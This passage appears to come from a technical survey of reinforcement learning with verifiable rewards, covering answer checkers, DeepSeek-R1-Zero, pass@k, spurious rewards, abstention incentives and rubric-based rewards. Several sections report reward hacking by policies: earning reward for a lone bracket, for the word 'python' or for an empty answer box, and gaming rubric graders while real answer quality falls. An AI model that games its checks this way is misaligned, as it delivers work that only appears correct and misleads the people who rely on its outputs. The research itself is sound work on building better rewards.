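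A language model can make this comparison instead. It receives the question, the reference answer and the answer being graded, and decides whether the two answers agree. This is easier than judging a response without a reference, because the matching model doesn't have to solve the problem. DeepSeek-AI used DeepSeek-V3 this way while collecting fine-tuning data for R1, with a prompt that asked for an analysis followed by a verdict of correct or incorrect.

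Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested a low-compute setup in which a matcher checks only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO. The model averaged 55.0 on six benchmarks when trained with rules alone and 57.3 when trained with a 1.5-billion-parameter matcher as a second check, which made training about a quarter longer. On science questions, where the rules wrongly rejected more answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

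Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the matcher to make it more accurate. Afterwards it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%. But the policy trained with it did worse, averaging 55.6 at its best, and after about 450 iterations it began to earn rewards for outputs such as a single bracket. A matcher that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgments throughout training. They recommend this kind of matcher for that reason, although they trained against only one.

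The matcher matters more when the answers are complicated. Aggarwal and colleagues built 248,000 training problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases where a popular rule-based library and o3 disagreed about whether an answer was correct, and people found o3 right in 158 of them. Because the sample includes only disagreements, it leaves out errors that both made. They got their best training results with a 120-billion-parameter matcher, much larger than the one Huang and colleagues used.

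### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed how far automatic checks can take a model by themselves. DeepSeek-AI trained it directly from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, with 16 outputs for each question. The reward was the sum of two rule-based rewards with equal weight:

$$r=r_{\mathrm{accuracy}}+r_{\mathrm{format}}$$

The accuracy reward came from matching the final answer with the key or running the code on test cases. The format reward required the reasoning tags specified in the prompt template. If each is worth 1, a wrong answer in the correct format earns as much as a correct answer in the wrong format. This stops mattering once the model learns the format, which is easy. When all 16 outputs follow it, the format reward adds the same amount to each, GRPO removes that amount by subtracting the group's mean, and only accuracy affects the update.

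Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs each, so the checks scored about 5.3 million outputs. The team measured progress on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when the team took the most common of several answers to each problem. Both final figures were well above the human competitors' average.

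The outputs also grew much longer, although neither reward depended on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped. Neither reward measured readability, and the traces were often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek-AI addressed these problems in the further stages that produced R1.

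DeepSeek-AI used no learned reward model for these tasks, either for final answers or for steps, because it had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also have required a lot of computation and complicated the training pipeline. The success of R1-Zero shows that a learned reward model is unnecessary when a program can check the answers. Some learned checkers might still work, at least in shorter runs on smaller models, as the matcher that worked for Huang and colleagues suggests.

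### Choosing problems by solve rate

Only groups that mix passes and failures teach the policy anything, and the chance of a mixed group depends on the solve rate $p$, the fraction of the policy's attempts that pass. For a group of $G$ outputs it is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

If the policy solves a problem half the time, a group of eight outputs will contain both correct and incorrect ones 99% of the time. That figure falls to 83% at a solve rate of 20% or 80%, 34% at 5%, and 15% at 2%. Larger groups help with hard problems. Using 16 outputs raises the last figure to 28%, but doubles the compute needed for generation.

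Many developers therefore filter their problems before training. They sample several outputs for each problem from the starting model and keep the problems it solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time. Lambert lists OLMo 3, Phi-4 Reasoning and Skywork OR-1 among the models trained this way. The filter goes out of date as the policy improves, since a problem it solved 70% of the time at the start may soon become too easy. Some projects, including Kimi 1.5, therefore filter during training as well, skipping problems that have become too easy and saving the hardest for later. OLMo 3's developers also discarded groups of outputs that all received the same reward and refilled each batch with new groups.

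A measured solve rate depends on the checker as well as the policy. A problem with a wrong answer key will appear unsolvable and should be filtered out. But a problem will also appear unsolvable if the checker cannot parse the policy's correct answer. *TinyV* warns that developers often leave out problems that are hard to check by rules, so models get less training on those kinds of answers.

### When the checker is wrong

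A checker makes a false negative when it rejects a correct output and a false positive when it accepts an incorrect one. Rule-based answer checkers mostly make false negatives. Huang and colleagues tested three popular ones on mathematics. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. This false negative rate was higher on harder datasets and for stronger models, whose answers were more varied.

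Language models used as checkers often err in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared both kinds of checker on 500 answers to MATH problems. In one case, the language model accepted an empty answer box when the correct answer was -50. The other results in the table come from Gupta and Joshi's survey. The denominators differ, so the rows show the direction of the errors better than their relative size.

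| Check | Correct work rejected | Incorrect work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Three rule-based checkers, mathematics | 14% of correct answers | Under 1% of accepted answers were wrong |
| Rule-based checker, MATH | 52 of 500 answers | 0 of 500 answers |
| Language-model judge, MATH | 81 of 500 answers | 168 of 500 answers |
| AceMath-7B, a reward model used as a checker | 39.2% of correct answers | 2.0% of incorrect answers |
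| Original unit tests of MBPP, a set of short programming problems | Not reported | 15.3% of programs that a larger suite rejected; about half of these were really wrong |

False positives do more damage when the policy is right less often. Suppose a checker rejects 20% of correct outputs and accepts 5% of incorrect ones. If the policy solves 25% of problems, then 2,500 of every 10,000 outputs are correct and the checker rewards 2,000 of them. It also rewards 375 of the 7,500 incorrect ones, so 16% of the 2,375 rewarded outputs are wrong. If the policy solves only 2% of problems, the checker rewards 160 correct outputs and 490 incorrect ones, so 75% of the rewarded outputs are wrong.

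| Policy's true solve rate | Correct outputs rewarded, per 10,000 | Incorrect outputs rewarded, per 10,000 | Share of rewarded outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 6% |
| 25% | 2,000 | 375 | 16% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 36% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 75% |
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 100% |

False positives also weaken the difficulty filter. A problem that the policy can never solve should produce only groups of failures, which have no effect. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong outputs, 34% of groups of eight contain at least one accepted output. When there is exactly one, GRPO gives that wrong output an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size.

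It may seem that a policy could not learn anything when three quarters of its rewards are for wrong answers. But each correct output still has an 80% chance of a reward and each incorrect one only a 5% chance. If the errors are random, a habit that leads to wrong answers rarely earns a reward, and over many samples training makes it less likely. Gupta and Joshi express this with the quantity

$$J=1-\text{false positive rate}-\text{false negative rate}$$

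which is the difference between the average rewards of correct and incorrect outputs. Here it is 0.75, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. When GRPO's division by the standard deviation is left aside, random errors shrink the average learning signal by this factor. At $J=0$ the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero it favours wrong answers.

Now suppose that the checker accepts every output with an empty box, and that these make up 5% of the wrong outputs at the start of training. The error rates are the same as before, but an empty box earns a reward every time, while a correct solution earns one only 80% of the time. The policy can therefore earn the most reward by leaving the box empty instead of solving the problem. A designer learns much more from a list of the outputs the checker misjudges, and whether the policy could learn to produce them, than from an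 average error rate.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 are mostly consistent with this account. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of training questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of MATH problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, so tolerance to noise also depends on the model. Rad and colleagues trained on programming problems and found that false positives led to worse results than false negatives at the same value of $J$.

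Egashira and colleagues tested checker errors that a policy can learn to trigger. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic problems ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with clean rewards. When it accepted any output that began with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Wrong answer keys have a different effect. Zhu and Kang replaced keys with wrong answers that the model tended to give, so training reinforced its existing mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Only rechecking the keys helped; a mathematical correction for noisy rewards did not, even when the researchers gave it the true error rates.

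Such corrections do work for some false negatives. One method sends about 10% of the answers that the rules reject to a small language model, uses its verdicts to estimate how often the rules are wrong, and adjusts the training updates to compensate. With real checkers, this scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than training with uncorrected rewards. The matcher in *TinyV* reviews the rejected answers directly. It gained about as much and made each training step 6% longer.

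Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used one, and few trained a model larger than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi also found that researchers almost always measure a checker's errors on a fixed set of outputs, even though the policy's outputs change during training. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of a run, and tracking a more trusted check alongside the training reward.

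## What training on checked answers teaches and what it leaves out

After RLVR, a model usually gets more benchmark problems right on its first attempt. It may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may just have become more consistent on problems it sometimes solved already, or better at following the benchmark's answer format. Telling these explanations apart requires more than one accuracy figure.

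### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled outputs is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt, it is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $n$ outputs per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

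which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ outputs that contain a correct one.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves the first 40% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, the rates are 90% and 0.1%.

| Samples per problem | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
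| 8 | 57% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 53% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

Accuracy has more than doubled, but the base model does better with five or more samples. At large $k$, both models are almost certain to solve the first problem, so the average depends almost entirely on how often each solves the second.

A user who takes one answer from a chatbot benefits only from better pass@1. Pass@k matters more when a checker can pick the correct output from many, as in a search for a formal proof. It also matters for further training, since a policy can't learn to repeat a correct solution that it never samples. But at large $k$, lucky guesses can raise pass@k. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@256 of about 23%.

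### The dispute over new ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether RLVR teaches a model to do anything its base model cannot. They compared each trained model with its base model in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of the mathematics models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which another project had trained with GRPO and a reward for correctness alone. They gave both models in each pair the same prompts, without worked examples.

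The trained models scored higher at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ rose to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at $k=128$. In the team's own runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so a weak penalty did not preserve the base model's range of solutions.

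The team also checked whether the base models were just guessing. Of the hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved at all, 24 of 25 had at least one output with correct reasoning, as did 5 of 6 of the hardest AIME problems. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the team tested this on only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model more efficient at reaching solutions that its base model could already reach. By contrast, their distilled model, which was trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces, scored above its base model at every $k$.

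Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object to the metric. They count an output only if its final answer is right and a language model judges its reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained models in their tests stayed ahead of the base models at large $k$.

The crossing is less certain than it looks in the published curves. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, points out that the estimates for neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same outputs, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang retested nine public models at their usual token limits. Four came from Yue and colleagues' study, and all four fell behind their base models at some $k$. Only one passed a joint test for an early gain and a later loss, and it failed after correction for the number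 of tests. However, these tests could easily miss a small loss, with about a one-in-five chance of detecting it in one typical comparison.

The token limit alone can determine whether the curves cross. At 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit on 30.6% of its outputs and the trained model on 12.2%, and unfinished outputs count as wrong. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves didn't cross at 8,000 tokens but clearly did at 32,000. Yang therefore ran a cleaner comparison at 32,000 tokens, using 1,060 competition problems that he checked for overlap with the other problem sets in his study.

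| Trained model | Base pass@1 | Trained pass@1 | Trained minus base at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% | 68% | -2.0 points |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% | 72% | -2.1 points |
| AceReason-7B | 74% | 80% | +0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% | 78% | -0.1 points |

The losses of the two smaller models are statistically clear, while the differences for the two larger models are too small to distinguish from zero. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. The 7-billion-parameter models show no clear loss up to 128 samples, though one could still appear at larger $k$.

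The losses come from a small group of problems. For example, the base model solved two AIME problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each, but after ProRL's training the model solved one 105 times and the other not at all. Across the model pairs, Yang found that hard problems improved on average, and that the whole loss came from 2% to 3% of the problems the base model had solved. On those, the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which the policy commits to a wrong approach before it has sampled the rare correct one. GRPO can't correct this while every output in the group is wrong.

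Training for too long makes the losses worse. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes over its data. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth pass would have kept nearly all of the accuracy and avoided that drop.

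A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. Chen and colleagues found that a fair number of problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more of the previously solvable ones stopped being solved. Some of these gains must be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Their second experiment is better evidence. When they updated the policy only on problems where all eight sampled outputs were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

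Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) makes the strongest claim for new ability, arguing that most runs are too short and too narrow. Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model could then solve some kinds of puzzle that its base model failed at every attempt. At large $k$, pass@k rose most on tasks where the base model was weak, and fell on some mathematics benchmarks. This is consistent with Yang's result, since his problems were all mathematics, where the base model was already strong.

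Some results fit either view. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model as it trained on grade-school problems. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The base model could already solve nearly all the problems given enough attempts, which they take as evidence that the knowledge was there before training. But pass@256 would also rise if training had taught the model to solve new problems. The base model left so few problems unsolved that this benchmark can't distinguish between the two views.

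A higher pass@1 is therefore good evidence that a model has become more reliable, but weak evidence that it has learned to solve new kinds of problem. Most of the mathematics results fit Yue and colleagues' account, but the base model is not a fixed upper limit in every setting. A test of a particular training run needs to give the base and trained models the same problems and enough tokens to finish. Adding problems helps more than adding samples per problem. In Yang's simulations, 4,000 problems with 128 samples each gave an 88% chance of detecting a loss, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems with 512 samples each, although the total number of samples was the same.

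### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Accuracy can also rise when the reward contains no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, replacing the usual answer check with increasingly poor ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| An output earned 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
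|---|---|
| Its answer was correct | 29.1 points |
| Its answer matched the starting model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 points |
| Its answer matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin came up heads | 21.4 points |
| It had anything at all inside an answer box | 13.8 points |

For the third reward, the team kept only the training problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that wrong answer. The results did not hold for other model families. OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers, and Llama models stayed the same or got worse with most of the poor rewards.

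Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to habits from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math often works through a problem by writing Python code, although it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with any of the poor rewards raised the share of outputs containing code from 65% to around 90% or more. This increase can't be the whole explanation, because if accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added only about 8 points to overall accuracy, and a rise to 100% less than 12.

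Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem's text, completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, also support this explanation. The weaker rewards changed accuracy by between -0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewards based on correct answers had a clear advantage.

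Part of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat template, so any training that gets the model used to the test prompt will raise its score.

None of this explains how random rewards can push the policy in a consistent direction, since upward and downward updates should cancel out on average. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping, which limits the ratio by which a token's probability can change. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tended to write.

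Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. By their calculation, clipping provides no useful learning signal. It makes the model's outputs less varied, but they found that this alone does not improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ, which we would not expect from contamination or from a habit specific to Qwen2.5-Math. Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes models trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether a request to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. The prompt seems to bring out behaviour that the model already has, which some random updates then strengthen. More than one of these explanations could be true, and nobody has yet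 measured how much each contributes.

These experiments suggest that a developer testing a new reward should also train the same model in the same way with a random reward and, in a separate run, with a reward for format alone. On MATH-500, rewarding correct answers raised the score by 7.7 points more than rewarding at random, and this difference is a better measure of the answer key's value than the full 29.1-point gain. The developer should measure gains against the base model with its best prompt, and repeat the comparison on a second model family and on problems written after the models' training data ended.

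### Guessing and abstention

Even with a correct answer key and an error-free checker, a pass-or-fail reward ignores whether the model knew the answer. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models state falsehoods confidently. They compare the model to a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, and show that most major benchmarks use the same scoring.

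GRPO strengthens the incentive to guess. Suppose a group of eight outputs contains one lucky guess, three wrong guesses and four abstentions. The lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven outputs each get -0.38, so the update discourages an honest "I don't know" as much as a false answer.

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the prompt. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-w$, then answering with confidence $p$ has an expected reward of $p-w(1-p)$. This is positive only when

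$$p>\frac{w}{1+w}$$

With a deduction of 3, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when confidence is above 75%. In the group of eight, the lucky guess would get +1.26, each wrong guess -1.26 and each abstention +0.63. The update would favour abstaining, which is the right result when only one guess in four is correct.

OpenAI published an example with the paper that uses SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but with 3 points deducted per error, it would average -2.01 points per question and the newer one -0.56. This comparison of two different models shows how the scoring rule changes their ranking, but it doesn't show what training with such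 a deduction would do.

A deduction can also backfire in training, because a policy that is right less than 75% of the time on most problems can score higher by abstaining on all of them. Once every output in a group is an abstention, the policy stops learning from that problem. The developer would have to start with a small deduction or choose easier problems.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid the fixed threshold. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and then a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

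$$r=c-(q-c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability forecast. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.9 gives an expected reward of -0.27, while stating 0.3 gives +0.09. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the chance $p$ of being right, and it is then $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, and it gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

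The team tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the error was 0.37 after ordinary RLVR and 0.03 after RLCR, with about the same accuracy. On mathematics, the error was 0.26 after RLVR and 0.10 after RLCR. Ordinary RLVR also made calibration worse on tasks outside the training data, whereas RLCR improved it. RLCR needs only one extra number from the model and the same answer key. Developers can withhold answers below whatever confidence the application requires, though the method doesn't make the model itself abstain.

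### Correct answers from unsound reasoning

An answer reward also gives full credit to a correct result that the model reached through faulty reasoning. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, measured the effect in chess, where an engine can check each claim in a trace. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 analyses in a fixed format, listing candidate moves and an estimated chance of winning for each. Then they trained it with GRPO to find the best move.

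The model's choice of move improved from 21.2% correct to 53.4%, but its analysis got worse. The average error in its estimated chances of winning rose from 31 to 45 percentage points, and the share of positions in which it chose the move it had rated highest fell from 96% to 72%. The trace had become a poorer guide to how good the position was and to why the model chose its move. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on grade-school mathematics, where final answers improved while the arithmetic in the steps got worse.

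The model could learn to choose better moves without its analysis getting worse. When the team also rewarded the claims that a program could check, the model found the best move 53.6% of the time and followed its own ratings in 98% of positions.

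## Building a reward for answers no rule can check

No program can check whether medical advice is sound, a research report is thorough or a short story is worth reading. These requests have no reference answer, and two excellent responses may have almost no wording in common. Preference rankings still work, but they record which response a person chose, not why. With a rubric, the developer writes the reasons down in advance as a list of weighted criteria. A grader marks each response against the criteria, and a formula turns the marks into a reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement and follows their spread from evaluating language models to training them.

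### From criteria to a reward

Someone first has to write the criteria. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, used a separate human-written rubric for each prompt. On average, annotators wrote 10.4 criteria per everyday request, and experts wrote 18 per problem in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. Each criterion covers a single point that a grader can mark yes or no. Having a language model write the rubrics, often from a reference answer, is much cheaper.

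The writer then weights each criterion by its importance, either with a number or with a label such as "essential" or "optional" that the developer converts to a number. Criteria that describe faults get negative weights.

Next the grader marks the response. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) queries the grader once per criterion, and each time the grader returns a yes or no with a short justification. Marking 16 responses to one prompt on seven or eight criteria takes about 120 queries.

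The usual reward is the weight of the criteria met, less any penalties, divided by the total positive weight:

$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0}w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. For a penalty, $s_i$ is 1 if the response contains the fault. Suppose a user describes a severe headache that came on within seconds, and the rubric has four positive criteria and one penalty.

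| Criterion | Weight | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care now | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that such a headache can mean bleeding in the brain | 3 | Yes | No |
| Lists other danger signs, such as a stiff neck | 2 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 1 | No | No |
| Recommends aspirin, which can make bleeding worse | -4 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 8/11 = 0.73 | (7 - 4)/11 = 0.27 |

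The denominator leaves out the penalty because the best possible response doesn't incur it. The highest possible score is therefore 1, while a response with enough faults can score below 0, as *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) explains for research reports. Some developers raise negative scores to 0. Training would then treat a response that only recommended aspirin the same as a blank one, because both would score 0.

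Other developers replace the penalty with a criterion that earns points for avoiding the mistake, such as "does not recommend aspirin", and divide by the sum of all the weights. The two responses would then score 12/15 = 0.80 and 7/15 = 0.47. If no negative score has been raised to 0, both methods give the same advantages in standard GRPO, which removes any fixed shift or scaling when it computes advantages within a group.

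### An early case: rules for refusals

OpenAI used a similar method for safety before rubric rewards became common. Some of its raters had preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere, and correcting such mistakes meant paying for new labels. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) instead breaks the safety policy into simple propositions about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" and "is judgmental". Rules then define which combinations are ideal for each kind of request. A request for criminal advice should get a brief apology and a plain refusal, while a harmless question that mentions violence should get an answer.

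A grader reads the response and one proposition, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a feature $\phi_i$. The total reward adds these features to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness:

$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}=R_{\mathrm{rm}}+\sum_i w_i\phi_i$$

The team fitted the weights instead of choosing them by hand. For each prompt it generated four responses whose correct order it knew, for example one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. For every pair in which response $a$ should rank above response $b$, the loss is

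$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\mathrm{tot}}(b)-R_{\mathrm{tot}}(a)\big)$$

which falls to zero once the better response leads by at least 1. There are only about 20 weights for each kind of request, so the fit takes minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled just 518 responses by hand, to tune the grader's prompts. The grader's size mattered a great deal, and its accuracy on these labels rose from 44% with the smallest model to 94% with the largest.

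Mu and colleagues compared three policies, and members of the team rated the responses without knowing which policy had written them.

| Training data for safety | Responses free of forbidden content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The gain over helpfulness training looks small here, but this test had only 70 requests that called for a refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the share of responses without forbidden content was 69% after helpfulness training, 96% with the rules and almost 100% with human ratings. The model trained on human ratings was the safest, but it refused 15% of safe requests. The rules work well for refusals because a company can specify in advance what a good refusal contains. That is much harder for a medical consultation,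 where each case needs its own criteria.

### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a separate rubric for each prompt as the whole reward. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers, and had OpenAI models turn each answer into a rubric of seven or eight criteria on average. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric gives 5 points for the correct formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first.

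They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per prompt, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In one version, the grader marked each rubric criterion separately, and the weights of the criteria the response met were added up. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The baselines used the same 1-to-10 scale without a rubric, with or without the reference answer.

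The single score with a rubric worked best overall. Its relative gain over the single score without a rubric or reference was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

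A further experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, which allowed a comparison with the physicians' own rubrics.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
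| Rubric written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

A rubric written without the reference answer improved on the plain score by about 8 points, roughly as much as showing the grader the reference answer. Writing the rubric from the reference answer added about 4 points more. This kind of training has an advantage on HealthBench, because responses there are graded against rubrics and the team evaluated with the same GPT-4o-mini that supplied the rewards. The smaller gain on GPQA is better evidence that the model learned more than how to satisfy a grader, because GPQA questions have an answer key.

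The rubric's breadth mattered more than its details. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, but removing the penalties left it unchanged and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the penalties were too vague to help, because a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting which mistakes the policy will make.

### When the marks should not simply add up

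A weighted sum lets a response make up for a serious omission with minor points. In the headache example, a response scores 6/11 = 0.55 if it explains the risk of bleeding, lists the danger signs and uses plain language, but never tells the user to get emergency care. A response that gives only the emergency advice scores 5/11 = 0.45.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures what this does in training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether the response gets the main decision right for this user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained responses were four times as long, but cutting their length by 42% did not restore the second score. When the researchers grouped the same criteria without rewording them, and gave points only if a response met every criterion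 in a group, they recovered a third of the loss. Having the grader score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, which is consistent with the better results Gunjal and colleagues got from a single score.

The full method in the paper also gives each group a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's points. The model trained with it scored 35.0 on HealthBench and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model's 54.1 on those criteria. Two graders that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers but almost always preferred the trained model's answers on writing tasks.

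Other projects from 2026 change the sum in related ways. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion. *RUBAS* (2026), which covers the safety of AI agents, divides its rubric into dimensions and gives a whole dimension a penalty score if the agent violates a strict criterion in it. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts each mark for the criteria it depends on, so a response might earn less for explaining a diagnosis if the diagnosis is wrong. But if every response in a GRPO group fails an essential criterion, an all-or-nothing rule makes all the rewards zero, and the policy learns nothing from the other criteria.

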